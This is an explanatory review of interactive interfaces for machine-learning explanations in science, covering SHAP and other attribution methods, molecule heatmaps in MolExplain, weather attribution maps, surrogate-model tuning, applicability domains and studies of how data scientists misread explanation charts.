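# Interactive interfaces for exploring machine-learning explanations in scientific work

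## What an explanation tells a scientist about a model and about the world

Scientists in many fields now train machine-learning models on their data. Such a model takes a description of a case (a molecule, a patch of atmosphere, a stretch of genome) and returns a prediction about it. The prediction usually comes with no reasons, because the model calculates it from thousands or billions of numbers that were fitted to data rather than chosen by a person. In the technical sense, an explanation is an account, computed from a trained model, of what the model's predictions depend on. Research on producing explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. An explanation interface is software that presents an explanation to a person. An interactive one also lets that person respond to it, for example by clicking for detail, editing the input and running the model again, or typing a question.

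A chemist has a cyclic peptide, a small ring of amino acids that might make a good drug if it could get into cells. A model puts the chance that the peptide crosses a cell membrane at 42%. The chemist would like a higher number, but this one gives "no structural basis for deciding what to change", as *MolExplain* (Dhararag and Cashman, 2026) puts it. The paper introduces a tool that colours the parts of a molecule by their effect on the prediction. The colours show which parts lowered the model's number, but not which parts keep the molecule out of the cell, which is what the chemist wants to know.

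### Four kinds of explanation

Most interfaces for scientists build on a few types of explanation. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes about ten, and four matter most here.

A *feature attribution* gives each feature (each item in the model's description of a case) a signed number for how far that feature moved the prediction from a baseline, often the model's average prediction. For the peptide, a nitrogen–hydrogen group might get −0.06 and a benzene ring +0.04. A chemist can use an attribution to see which features raised or lowered this prediction, and by what share, but not to find out what the prediction would become if one of them were altered.

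An *ICE curve* (for individual conditional expectation) shows how a model's prediction for one case responds to a single feature. The software moves that feature through a range of values, keeps the others fixed, and plots the prediction at each step. The curve doesn't show what happens when two features have to move together. Averaging the curves of many cases gives a partial dependence plot, which is easier to read but can hide differences between cases. If the curves rise for half the cases and fall for the other half, the average can be flat.

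A *counterfactual explanation* starts from the output. It is a small change to the input that would change the model's output in a stated way, such as "with a methyl group on this nitrogen, the model would class the peptide as permeable". Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the search for one as a minimisation. Among inputs $x'$ that could really occur, find the one with the smallest

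$$d_Y\big(m(x'),\,y_{\text{rel}}\big)+\lambda\, d_X(x,x')$$

where $m(x')$ is the model's output for the altered input, $y_{\text{rel}}$ is the output the scientist wants, $x$ is the actual case, and the two $d$'s measure distance. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises straying from the actual case. A counterfactual can answer what would be enough to change the model's output; it cannot answer whether the real molecule would follow suit.

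A *rule* is an if-then statement, such as "if the peptide has more than four exposed nitrogen–hydrogen groups, the model predicts that it won't cross." Some models are built from rules. More often, software fits a small decision tree to the outputs of a large model and extracts the rules from the tree. A rule describes the conditions under which the model tends to give a certain output, but a rule extracted from a tree doesn't describe the large model in cases where the two disagree.

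Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, call the hope for a single best explanation method a fallacy, because different methods measure slightly different things (relevance, sensitivity, interaction) under different assumptions about the data. It is more useful to ask about an explanation's *scope*, the set of questions it can validly answer.

### Sharing out a prediction

The best-known feature-attribution method is SHAP. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the distance between the baseline and the prediction. Write $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are available. With $n$ features in all, feature $j$ receives

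$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the full set of features. The bracket is what feature $j$ adds when it joins the features already in $S$. The rest of the formula averages that addition, first over all sets of the same size and then over the sizes.

With two features, A and B, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Suppose the model gives these predictions:

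| Features available | Prediction |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 |
| A alone | 0.40 |
| B alone | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.80 |

Feature A adds 0.10 when it comes first (0.30 to 0.40) and 0.30 when it comes second (0.50 to 0.80), so its share is the average, 0.20. Feature B adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its share is 0.30. The two shares sum to exactly the 0.50 rise from 0.30 to 0.80, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

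The example also shows that a feature's score can differ from the effect of removing it. Alone, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.20, but together they raise the prediction by 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and the formula splits it equally between A and B without showing that it did. A chemist would therefore see "A: +0.20", but removing A would lower the prediction by 0.30, from 0.80 to 0.50.

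Most models need a value for every feature, so to compute $v(S)$ the software fills in the missing features with values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions. It can draw those values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are (the *marginal* version), or only from cases that match the known features (the *conditional* version). The two versions give the same result when features are independent of one another, but features in scientific data rarely are, so the choice can change $v(S)$.

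### From explanation to model, from model to world

A scientist who learns something about nature from an explanation makes two inferences. The first is from the explanation to the model. For example, if a chemical group has a negative attribution, the scientist infers that it lowered the model's prediction. The second is from the model to the phenomenon, when the scientist infers from the lower prediction that the group hinders the real molecule. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes this as a chain of approximations, in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon.

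The standard for the link between explanation and model is *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, but an unfaithful explanation can be very plausible. For the link between model and phenomenon, Oh and Jin use *reliability*, which is how well the predictions match what happens.

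A scientist can check the first inference, about the model, on a computer. Anyone with access to the model can change an input and run it again. Researchers in causal inference call this an intervention, as opposed to an observation of which things occur together. Karimi (2026) stresses this difference in *Position* and argues that nearly every question people try to answer with an explanation is causal, whether it concerns the data, the model or a single decision. Experiments on a model are quick, but experiments on peptides take weeks, and experiments on past events such as last year's monsoon are impossible.

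Freiesleben and colleagues give the most careful account of what is needed to draw conclusions about a phenomenon from a model. They begin with the traditional approach, which uses simple statistical models in which every part represents something. In their example, a linear model of pupils in Portuguese schools, each extra point in Portuguese (on a scale of 0 to 20) is associated with 0.77 of a point more in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A researcher can read this association directly from the coefficient. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes of the pupils predicts the mathematics grade much better, cutting the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights represents anything in a school. Only the model as a whole represents the phenomenon, so the researcher has to query the whole model.

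Their procedure starts from a question about the world, in this case how the expected mathematics grade varies with the Portuguese grade. The researcher then asks whether a *perfect* predictor could help to answer it. If even the perfect one couldn't, the trained one certainly can't. Here it could: for each Portuguese grade, average the network's predictions over the pupils who have about that grade. The resulting curve climbs steeply between grades 8 and 17 and looks flatter outside that range. Finally the researcher puts error bands on the curve, which allow both for the network being imperfect and for the data being finite. (The combined band rests on an assumption nobody can test, that the training procedure gets the right answer on average.)

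The first requirement is that the model predicts accurately. A model that minimises squared error can at best approach the true average outcome for each combination of features, and its explanations are informative about the world only to the extent that it gets close. Even a good model can have a large error if the recorded features don't determine the outcome, which is useful to know.

The data also have to represent the cases in question. In the school example, very few pupils scored below 8 in Portuguese, and the error bands in that range are so wide that the shape of the curve means little. An interface that draws the curve without error bands would hide this.

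Causal claims need causal assumptions on top of both. A perfect predictor captures which grades go together, but it can't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise a pupil's mathematics grade, because a third factor, such as a quiet place to do homework, might raise both grades. Freiesleben and colleagues list several exceptions. For example, a partial dependence plot from an optimal model does show a causal effect if the other measured features account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome. Here, this condition is a claim about schools, which the researcher has to supply and defend. Otherwise, the researcher needs a causal model, learned from experiments or from strong assumptions.

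### When features move together

A faithful explanation of a model misleads scientists most about the world when the model's features are correlated. Suppose an ecologist trains a model to predict whether an alpine plant grows at a site from the site's altitude and mean temperature. In the region that supplied the data, temperature falls so regularly with altitude that each can be predicted from the other. The plant responds only to temperature, but the trained model happens to use only altitude. The model will pass every test on new sites from the same region, because altitude predicts the plant's presence there as well as temperature does.

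For one site the model predicts 0.90, against an average of 0.50. Marginal Shapley values give altitude +0.40 and temperature zero. These values describe the model correctly, but they reverse the roles that altitude and temperature play for the plant. An ecologist who read them as a description of the plant would wrongly conclude that a warming climate won't affect it, because the site's altitude will stay the same.

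Conditional Shapley values give a different result. Knowing the temperature is as good as knowing the altitude, so $v$ is 0.50 with no features and 0.90 with either or both, and the formula gives each feature 0.20. This is a reasonable description of the region, because both measurements are equally informative about where the plant grows. But it credits temperature with half the rise in the model's output even though the model never uses temperature, which would badly mislead someone trying to debug the model.

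An ICE curve doesn't answer the question either. When altitude is fixed at 2,000 metres and temperature is varied from −5 to 25 degrees, the curve is flat, but nearly every point on it describes a place that doesn't exist in the region. Freiesleben and colleagues note that an ICE curve corresponds to something in the phenomenon only where the combination of values can actually occur.

They resolve the confusion by separating two tasks. In a *model audit*, someone checks a model against what they already know. Impossible combinations work well here because the flat curve immediately exposes the reliance on altitude. In *scientific inference*, someone wants to learn from the model, and invented cases are acceptable only if they could credibly pass for real observations. An interface with a slider for each feature is in effect an audit tool, whatever the user intends.

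Even with the right method, the ecologist cannot determine from the data whether the plant responds to temperature or altitude, because the two always vary together. Observations from a cold valley, where both altitude and temperature are low, would help, as would a transplant experiment.

### Can explanations of models teach anything about nature?

Oh and Jin think that reliability and faithfulness cannot by themselves show that a model works the way nature does, and that better methods won't change this. A reliability check compares the model's outputs with the phenomenon's outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither examines the phenomenon's inner workings, so even a perfect score on both leaves open whether the model reaches its outcomes the way nature does. In the alpine plant example, the model is reliable, at least within its region, and the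 explanation is faithful to it, but the mechanism is wrong.

*Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the astronomical models of Ptolemy and Copernicus, which used circles upon circles to predict the planets' motions very well for their time but gave little understanding of why the planets move as they do. A flawless explanation of such a model would have described the circles without explaining why the planets move that way.

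Oh and Jin still allow a weaker use, in which an explanation may suggest how the phenomenon *possibly* works, as opposed to how it actually works. The suggestion must fit earlier theory, match evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or be open to a test; otherwise it is only a fact about the model.

Mengaldo (2024), in *Explainable AI and the Scientific Method*, is more hopeful. Mengaldo calls the data a model relied on for a result the "machine view", and proposes that scientists compare it with the "human view", the existing body of knowledge. Agreement between the two supports using the model in critical settings such as medicine, while a conflict may point to something new to discover. The machine view has to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts, and the model should predict at least about as well as the best theory-driven methods. Mengaldo uses a thought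 experiment on heart traces and weather data to illustrate how a discovery might happen, but doesn't report an actual one.

The two positions are closer than they look. Mengaldo assumes that the model is causal and has learned something real about the phenomenon, and warns that scientists may otherwise chase spurious correlations. Oh and Jin argue that this assumption has to be justified from elsewhere. They also don't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who promise associations with error bars but no mechanisms. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing something about the world. Explanations can provide such knowledge under the conditions above if a well-measured association counts, but not on their own if only a mechanism does.

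Agreement with theory deserves more suspicion than Mengaldo gives it. Scientists choose features that theory already marks as relevant, so almost any attribution will look sensible to them. A botanist who expected altitude to matter would have found the alpine model reassuring. Conflict with theory is more informative, but the explanation may be unfaithful to the model, or the model may rely on a quirk of the dataset. It makes sense to check for these problems first, since they are easier to check than a new theory. Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*, a survey of AI in science to which Mengaldo also contributed, complain that researchers often skip these checks and take the accuracy and reproducibility of explanations at face value. They call the result "illusionary" knowledge.

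Biecek and Samek want more explanations that help people question a model, whether to find its faults or to extract what it has learned, and fewer that justify its outputs.

### The loop, and how many interfaces support it

With an interactive interface, a scientist works in a loop, looking at an explanation, forming a hypothesis, probing the model, and revising the hypothesis. For example, a chemist sees a nitrogen–hydrogen group marked as lowering the prediction and supposes that the hydrogen is responsible. The chemist then redraws the molecule with a methyl group in place of the hydrogen and runs the model again. If the prediction rises, the chemist keeps the hypothesis for now; otherwise, the chemist needs a new one.

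All of that happens inside the computer and tests a hypothesis about the model. The scientific method, as Pion-Tonachini and colleagues describe it, follows the same steps (observe, form a hypothesis, derive a prediction that could fail, run a controlled experiment, repeat), but its experiments test hypotheses about the world. The fast loop on the computer is valuable mainly because it can help scientists decide which slow experiment to run. For example, a chemist might try a hundred edits to a molecule on screen in an afternoon and synthesise only one of the resulting molecules.

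A static picture supports only the first step, so Dale and colleagues ask for interfaces that let scientists explore explanations through visualisation, narration in ordinary language, and workflows built around hypotheses. Recent surveys suggest that interactive interfaces are common in the research literature, though far from universal. Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed 146 publications and counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) found that, of 85 articles that described their explanation design, 44 used interactive interfaces and 42 used static ones, with one article using both. They also cite earlier reviews in which static explanations were more common.

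Those shares probably make the field look better than it is. Both teams included interaction in their search terms and kept only work that involved real users, which leaves out the many papers that only print a chart of attributions. Both also finished searching before 2025, so they miss most of the recent systems built on large language models. Scientists are hard to find in the counts because chemistry, physics and the earth sciences don't have a category of their own in Cappuccio and colleagues' review, where the largest application areas are health, with 38 publications, and finance and economics, with 20. The reviewed studies measured users' trust most often, in 33 publications, while 14 measured how well people performed the task.

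## Drawing explanations on the object of study and changing the input

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score, but the features often mean nothing to a scientist. In MolExplain, the tool from the peptide example, the model's input is a row of 2,048 ones and zeros. Knowing that bit 1,314 lowered the prediction doesn't help a chemist, so the software has to map each score to something the chemist recognises, such as an atom in a drawing. A meteorologist needs the scores on a map, and a cell biologist needs them around the outline of a cell. Using the picture, the scientist can change the object, run the model again, and check whether the scores correctly indicated how the prediction would change.

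### From a structure to a heatmap

The chemist draws a molecule in MolExplain's sketching panel or types it as a SMILES string, a line of text that records which atoms are bonded to which. Software converts the string into a *Morgan fingerprint*. For each atom, it identifies the atom alone, everything within one bond of it, and everything within two bonds. A hashing formula assigns each of these neighbourhoods to one of 2,048 bits, which the software sets to one. The fingerprint records which small substructures are present, but not how many times each occurs or how the molecule folds in three dimensions. Dhararag and Cashman note that this folding affects permeability.

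An XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns the fingerprint into a probability that the peptide is permeable. The training data came from *CycPeptMPDB* (2023), a database of 7,334 cyclic peptides from 47 publications. A peptide counted as permeable if it scored at least −6 on a logarithmic scale in a laboratory test with an artificial membrane. On peptides held back from training, the classifier was right 79.8% of the time. Its ROC-AUC was 0.876, meaning it ranked a random permeable peptide above a random impermeable one 87.6% of the time.

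The accuracy is less impressive than it looks. *A methodology to correctly assess the applicability domain* (Geylan, De Maria and colleagues, 2024) found that 67.6% of the peptides it took from the same database were permeable, so a program that always answered "permeable" would be right about two times in three. Stronger models exist, such as *MSF-CPMP* (2025), which reports 90.6% accuracy, though on its own test. Dhararag and Cashman knowingly gave up some accuracy for a model whose predictions they could trace to atoms.

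SHAP gives each bit a signed score. For every bit that is on, the software looks up the neighbourhood that switched it on and divides the score equally among the atoms there. It then adds up each atom's shares from all the neighbourhoods that contain it.

Suppose one bit has a score of +0.06 and covers three atoms, so each receives +0.02. Another bit has a score of −0.10 and covers five atoms, so each receives −0.02. An atom that belongs to both neighbourhoods gets a total of zero, so the drawing leaves it uncoloured. An atom that plays no part in the prediction is also uncoloured, so the chemist can't tell the two apart.

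The equal split can also colour the wrong atom. In one of the paper's heatmaps, a methyl group is deep blue, the colour for parts that lower the prediction. Methyl groups are greasy and shouldn't hinder a molecule from entering a membrane. This one probably got its colour from the nitrogen–hydrogen group beside it, which does hinder entry and shares several neighbourhoods with it. Dhararag and Cashman expect a trained biochemist to recognise this error, and worry more about beginners.

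The heatmap cannot show every SHAP score. SHAP also scores bits that are off, because the absence of a substructure can lower a prediction just as the presence of another can. An absent substructure has no atoms to colour, so if the model predicts a lower value for a peptide because it lacks a certain methylated group, the heatmap cannot show that.

Another problem is that hashing sometimes assigns unrelated substructures to the same bit. In *Similarity maps*, which introduced the drawing method that MolExplain uses, Riniker and Landrum (2013) found that part of an amide group and part of a carbon chain shared a bit. Doubling the fingerprint from 1,024 to 2,048 bits didn't separate them. A model can't distinguish two substructures that share a bit, so a score from one of them will also colour the other wherever it occurs.

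Finally, the software divides each atom's total by the largest absolute total in the molecule, so that all values lie between −1 and 1. It draws a smooth patch of colour on each atom, red for positive and blue for negative, and lets neighbouring patches merge. The merged patches encourage the chemist to read the picture by region, which is sensible because the scores fit individual atoms only roughly.

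### Predict, edit, predict again

Dhararag and Cashman demonstrate the loop on a peptide from the held-out set. The model gives it a 42% chance of being permeable, and its measured value is −6.12, just under the threshold. In the heatmap, a nitrogen that already has a methyl group is red, as are the alkyl side chains and a benzene ring. Several backbone nitrogens that still have a hydrogen are blue, one of them very deep blue. The chemist in the example adds a methyl group to that nitrogen, submits the new structure, looks at the new heatmap and repeats the process. Once every backbone nitrogen has a methyl group, the prediction is 93.4%, and the nitrogens that were blue are red.

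Comparing the predictions for the two structures tests a hypothesis about the model better than the heatmap does. The rise from 42% to 93.4% comes from running the model on both structures, so it doesn't depend on whether the colours were meaningful. The chemist could test the blue methyl group the same way. If deleting it hardly changes the prediction, the colour was an artefact of the equal split.

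The example changes all the nitrogens, though, so you can't tell from the final figure what each methyl group contributed. A chemist could find out by methylating each nitrogen alone and then in combination. Five nitrogens would give 32 versions of the peptide, few enough for a program to run them all and list the results. The list would show the joint effects that Shapley values split up and hide.

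The use case does show that the model has encoded a known chemical rule. Methylating a backbone nitrogen removes a hydrogen that would otherwise bond with water, which makes it easier for the peptide to leave the water and enter the membrane. Nobody programmed this rule into MolExplain, but it was very likely present in the data. Geylan and colleagues point out that published permeability values come mostly from design strategies that improve permeability, and that backbone methylation is a common one. Recovering the rule is therefore good evidence that the pipeline works, but weaker evidence that it could find an unknown rule.

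The use case provides no evidence about the modified peptide, because nobody made or measured it. No chemist took part, and both the user and the peptide's target inside the cell are imaginary. Dhararag and Cashman list expert review and laboratory tests as next steps.

Methylation may help less in the laboratory than the model predicts. *Systematic Determination of the Impact of Structural Edits on Peptide Accumulation* (2025) measured peptides with increasing numbers of methylated nitrogens. One methyl group raised the amount of peptide that accumulated in mycobacteria, and a second raised it further. The peptide with three accumulated less, and adding more than three brought no further gain. Mycobacteria have unusual cell walls, so the result may not carry over to an artificial membrane, but the paper cites similar findings in mammalian systems. In *Improvement on Permeability of Cyclic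 Peptide/Peptidomimetic*, a review of the technique, Li, Li and Xu (2021) also expect the importance of each methylation to differ between peptides. Dhararag and Cashman worry that so many methyl groups could stop the peptide from binding to its target. They propose showing heatmaps for three or four properties side by side and flagging any atom that helps one property and harms another.

### Why the colours can't be compared between edits

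Dividing by the largest total makes each heatmap easy to read, but comparing two heatmaps can be misleading. Suppose a nitrogen has a total of −0.20 and a benzene ring has +0.05. The nitrogen gets the deepest blue and the ring a pale red, a quarter of full strength. The chemist then methylates the nitrogen, and its total becomes +0.01. The ring's total is still +0.05, but that is now the largest in the molecule, so the ring turns the deepest red. The edit appears to have made the ring four times as important, although the ring's contribution has not changed.

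Riniker and Landrum's figures show the size of the effect on real molecules. They trained a random forest, another model made of decision trees, to predict whether molecules act on a dopamine receptor. Instead of using SHAP, they scored each atom by switching off all its bits and recording how far the predicted probability fell. The deepest colour stood for a change of 0.66 in one molecule and 0.37 in another. Even a molecule in which no atom matters much would have one atom in the deepest colour.

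Rescaling preserves the sign of a score, so the change from blue to red in the use case is real, but the depth of colour can't be compared between pictures. Dhararag and Cashman acknowledge this and advise users to judge an edit by the predicted probability instead. That works for the molecule as a whole, but the chemist still can't tell whether a particular region became more or less important. An interface could show this by keeping one scale for the whole session and printing the value that the deepest colour represents. A single very large score early on would then make all later pictures pale, so it seems best to offer both scales and label them clearly.

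### Attributions on a weather map

Explanations of weather forecasts are harder to draw, because each forecast depends on several variables at many heights over the whole globe. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer for these explanations and connects it to Aurora, a large neural network from Microsoft that forecasts the weather six hours at a time. The user first chooses a single number to explain. In the paper's example, this is the forecast humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level on a summer day in 2024, averaged over a box around Zurich. GeoXplain then computes how much each grid cell of the input contributed to that number, and draws a separate map for each variable and height.

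One of its methods, Integrated Gradients, compares the actual weather with a blurred copy of it. The software moves from the blurred copy to the real thing in $n$ small steps and, at each step, measures how sensitive the forecast is to each cell. Cell $i$ receives

$$A_i=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the cell's actual value, $x'_i$ is its blurred value, $S$ is the forecast number and $x^{(k)}$ is the weather at step $k$. If a cell is 2 degrees warmer than in the blurred copy, and each degree adds 0.01 grams of water per kilogram of air to the forecast on average, the cell gets +0.02. Over all the inputs that the method varies, the scores should sum to the difference between the forecast from the real weather and the forecast from the blurred copy. In nine test cases the gap was mostly 1% or less, and never more than about 3%.

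Blurring removes small features and leaves large ones almost unchanged. In the middle of a heatwave that covers half of Europe, $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are therefore nearly equal, and the formula gives an attribution close to zero even if the forecast depends heavily on the heat. A map reader could easily miss this. The map also covers only part of the input, because Aurora starts from two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and GeoXplain draws the scores for the later one.

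For Zurich, the map shows a positive score for the temperature southeast of the city and a negative one for a region near Lyon. These patches show only the location and sign of the scores, and a meteorologist also needs to know the atmospheric conditions there, so Koprolin and colleagues put attributions and physical fields on the same map. GeoXplain can draw the scores as contour lines, which leaves colour free for temperature, humidity or wind. Adding the temperature field shows that the southeastern patch lies over slightly warmer air.

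The user can then see which regions of the original weather influence later forecasts. As the forecast reaches further ahead, the influential regions shift to western France and northern Spain, and the wind field shows air flowing from there towards Zurich. The model may have learned the transport of air masses. Koprolin and colleagues call this only plausible, and warn that agreement between two map layers does not establish a physical mechanism. A forecaster would already expect the influential regions to lie upwind, so the agreement is reassuring but should be treated with suspicion, because an explanation that matches expectations is easy to accept too readily.

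There is some evidence that the maps are faithful to the model. Replacing all of Aurora's learned weights with random ones made the Integrated Gradients maps almost blank in all 15 runs, so the patterns depend on what the model learned. RISE, another method, which hides random parts of the input and records how the forecast changes, highlighted similar regions around Zurich. But RISE is noisy. In the paper's tests, two independent sets of 1,024 random masks gave maps with an average correlation of 0.68. No weather or climate scientist has yet evaluated the viewer in a study.

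RISE in effect automates the chemist's edits, using blurring instead of redrawing. Editing weather data by hand is more awkward because cooling a patch of air southeast of Zurich without changing anything else creates an atmosphere whose winds and pressures no longer fit its temperatures. The model's training data may contain nothing like it.

In *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020) studied a network that estimates radar images from satellite images. They wanted to know what kind of cloud produces the strongest radar signal in the network's output. An optimiser free to choose any input found patterns that drove the output up but made no physical sense. So they built artificial storms from two overlapping bell-shaped bumps, one for the broad top of a thundercloud and one for the dome that pushes through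 it, and tried over 45,000 combinations of size, shape and sharpness. The network responded most strongly to storms with very sharp edges, which look like real storms seen from space. Limiting the inputs to these shapes gave an answer that a meteorologist could use because it kept the inputs close to things that exist.

### A network in place of a slow simulation

The loop also helps when the object of study is a slow computer program. In *NNVA*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019) worked with computational biologists who simulate a yeast cell preparing to mate. As the cell prepares, a protein called Cdc42 gathers on one side of it, and the biologists wanted to find settings that reproduce the tight cluster they see under a microscope. The simulation has 35 unknown parameters and a single run takes 2.3 hours on a supercomputing cluster, so trying out values by hand was impractical.

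Hazarika and colleagues ran the simulation on 3,000 random settings and trained a neural network to predict the results, as a *surrogate* for the simulation. The surrogate takes 0.25 seconds to predict the amount of Cdc42 at 400 points around the cell, which the interface draws as a coloured ring in the shape of the membrane. The biologist moves a slider for one of the 35 parameters, presses a button and sees the new ring beside the old one. Another ring-shaped heatmap shows which parameters each stretch of the membrane is most sensitive to, so the biologist knows which sliders to try.

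The biologist can also start from the result. After marking the part of the membrane where the protein should gather and the part where it should be scarce, the biologist asks for settings to match. For a point $i$ where there should be more protein, the software searches for the setting $x$ that maximises

$$f_i(x)-\lambda\lVert x-x'\rVert^2$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the predicted amount of protein and the second term penalises settings far from a reference point $x'$. Counterfactual explanations use the same device to keep a search near the actual case.

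Unlike the MolExplain example, this one ends with a test outside the model. Hazarika and colleagues ran the real simulation on 15 promising settings from the interface and measured clustering on a scale from 0, for protein spread evenly, to 1. Every setting scored above 0.5 and five scored above 0.8, a level that none of the 3,000 random runs had come near. The best reached 0.82, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for settings from earlier work with a simpler surrogate, and 0.87 for a photograph of a real cell. The surrogate had led the biologists to settings that work in the simulation, but only experiments on yeast can show whether the cells have those parameter values.

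Evidence about the interface is thinner. It consists of comments from the professor who created the simulation and two graduate students, all partners in the project. They found the tool very useful for tuning the simulation. They had more trouble with a view of the network's internal weights, which they thought required too much knowledge of neural networks.

NNVA also handles colour better than MolExplain. By default the ring uses a fixed colour range from 0 to 400, which the biologists chose, so each colour stands for the same value after every edit. The user can switch to a range that fits the current prediction when the differences are too faint to see.

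### Edits that leave the training data behind

Each edit takes the scientist further from a measured case. MolExplain's 42% could be compared with a laboratory value, but there is no such value for the 93.4%. Chemists call the range of molecules on which a model's predictions are reliable its *applicability domain*, and MolExplain's display doesn't mark where that range ends. The software rejects malformed SMILES strings but accepts any valid molecule. Dhararag and Cashman gave it a small molecule, although the model had trained only on cyclic peptides, and got a heatmap that agreed with textbook chemistry. They say this doesn't validate the model for small molecules. It does show that a heatmap can look normal outside the training data.

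Predictions deteriorate faster with some edits than with others. *A decoupled alignment kernel for peptide membrane permeability predictions* (Amirahmadi, Geylan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on the same database. When near-duplicates of the training peptides were kept out of the test, the ROC-AUC of an XGBoost model on fingerprints, much like MolExplain's, fell only from 0.863 to 0.839. Other models lost more on peptides with unfamiliar molecular frameworks. A leading graph neural network fell from 0.862 to 0.661, and the best model in the comparison fell from 0.897 to 0.804. Adding a methyl group leaves a peptide's framework intact, but enlarging its ring does not, so a chemist should trust the prediction less after enlarging the ring. More measurements would help, but *The Biggest Challenge for Prediction of Membrane Permeability of Cyclic Peptides* (Lamers, 2026)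 identifies their scarcity as the main obstacle in the field.

A high predicted probability doesn't guarantee that a prediction is reliable. In *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), software generated candidate odorants and kept 18,992 that a model gave a probability above 0.99 of having a smell. Only 68.5% of them lay inside the model's applicability domain. A chemist who repeatedly edits a molecule to raise its predicted probability is running a similar search by hand, and may also end up outside that domain.

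The simplest warning an interface could give after each edit is how similar the new molecule is to its closest match in the training data. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a free Python library, includes 11 ways of checking whether a molecule lies within the range of a training set. In *ToxLens* (2026), the average ROC-AUC of toxicity predictions rose from 0.77 for the quarter of test molecules least similar to the training data to 0.86 for the most similar quarter. But the trend was weak or irregular for some kinds of toxicity, and the paper warns against treating similarity as a rule for single molecules. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) also found distance from the training data only modestly useful for identifying unreliable predictions.

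Another approach is to let the model give an inconclusive answer. Geylan and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, which needs a set of measured peptides that were not used in training. For a new peptide, the software tries each label, "permeable" and "not permeable", and calculates what share of the measured peptides with that label fit the model at least as badly as the new one does. It keeps a label if the share is above a limit, such as 20%. With shares of 35% and 4%, only "permeable" remains. With 35% and 28%, the answer is "both", and with 10% and 4% it is "neither". Either of the last two answers would be a clear sign of an inconclusive prediction to a chemist who would otherwise see only a percentage and a colourful drawing.

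At this limit, the method guarantees that the true label will be among those kept at least 80% of the time. But the guarantee depends on the new peptides resembling the measured ones, so it can fail for edits far from them, where a chemist needs it most. Geylan and colleagues address this by adding some measured peptides from the new region to the comparison set, which doesn't require retraining the model but does require making and measuring those peptides.

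NNVA draws its warning on the object itself, as bands around the ring that show how much the surrogate's predictions vary. To measure this variation, it runs the surrogate many times with a random 30% of the units switched off in two of its layers. In a small demonstration with a known curve, the bands widened where the network had no training data. The bands would be useful to check during NNVA's searches, one of which pushed the predicted protein level above 400, the maximum the biologists had set.

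*Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) describes a web tool for chemists that already combines colours with warnings. It colours the positions in a molecule where a small change is likely to have a large effect on activity, and suggests edits. It flags very flexible molecules, for which some of its inputs are less reliable, and users are told to treat its suggestions about the type of change as hypotheses. They can also look up supporting evidence in a collection of 25 million pairs of molecules that differ by a single change. The tool looks for sudden jumps in activity between very similar molecules. Such jumps are a further reason not to rely on distance alone.

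These warnings should not prevent an edit. In the study of odorants, the share of molecules inside the applicability domain fell steadily as the molecules became more novel, so a strict filter would have removed the most original candidates first. A chemist may have good reason to pursue one of them, provided the interface makes clear that the prediction is closer to a guess.

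## Misread charts, conflicting explanations and equally good models

A well-drawn chart with a warning beside it helps only if the scientist reads it correctly. Reading a chart is a form of *sensemaking*, in which people fit evidence into an account of a situation and revise that account. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, borrow the idea from the organisational theorist Karl Weick and argue that research has concentrated on improving explanations and paid too little attention to the people reading them, whose identity, colleagues and surroundings shape what they understand. Someone who already has an account of the situation may take the chart as support for it.

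### What data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of how people use these charts. They asked six data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, then planted those problems in a set of 1994 US census records and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate software that fills in missing values. The models' predictions then spiked at age 38.

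Eleven other data scientists received the data, a model and its charts. Six had a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so a plot of the curves shows the model itself. Five had SHAP charts of a model built from decision trees. Only four of the eleven found the spike at 38 suspicious, and only one noticed that three different labels all meant "federal employee". Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. On average they caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion counted as a catch. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

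One participant ran a separate statistical test on age and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The results matched because both came from the same faulty data. Others trusted the charts because the software was public and popular. One complained that the axes covered different ranges in different charts, the same problem as with MolExplain's rescaled colours. Many others overlooked this and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

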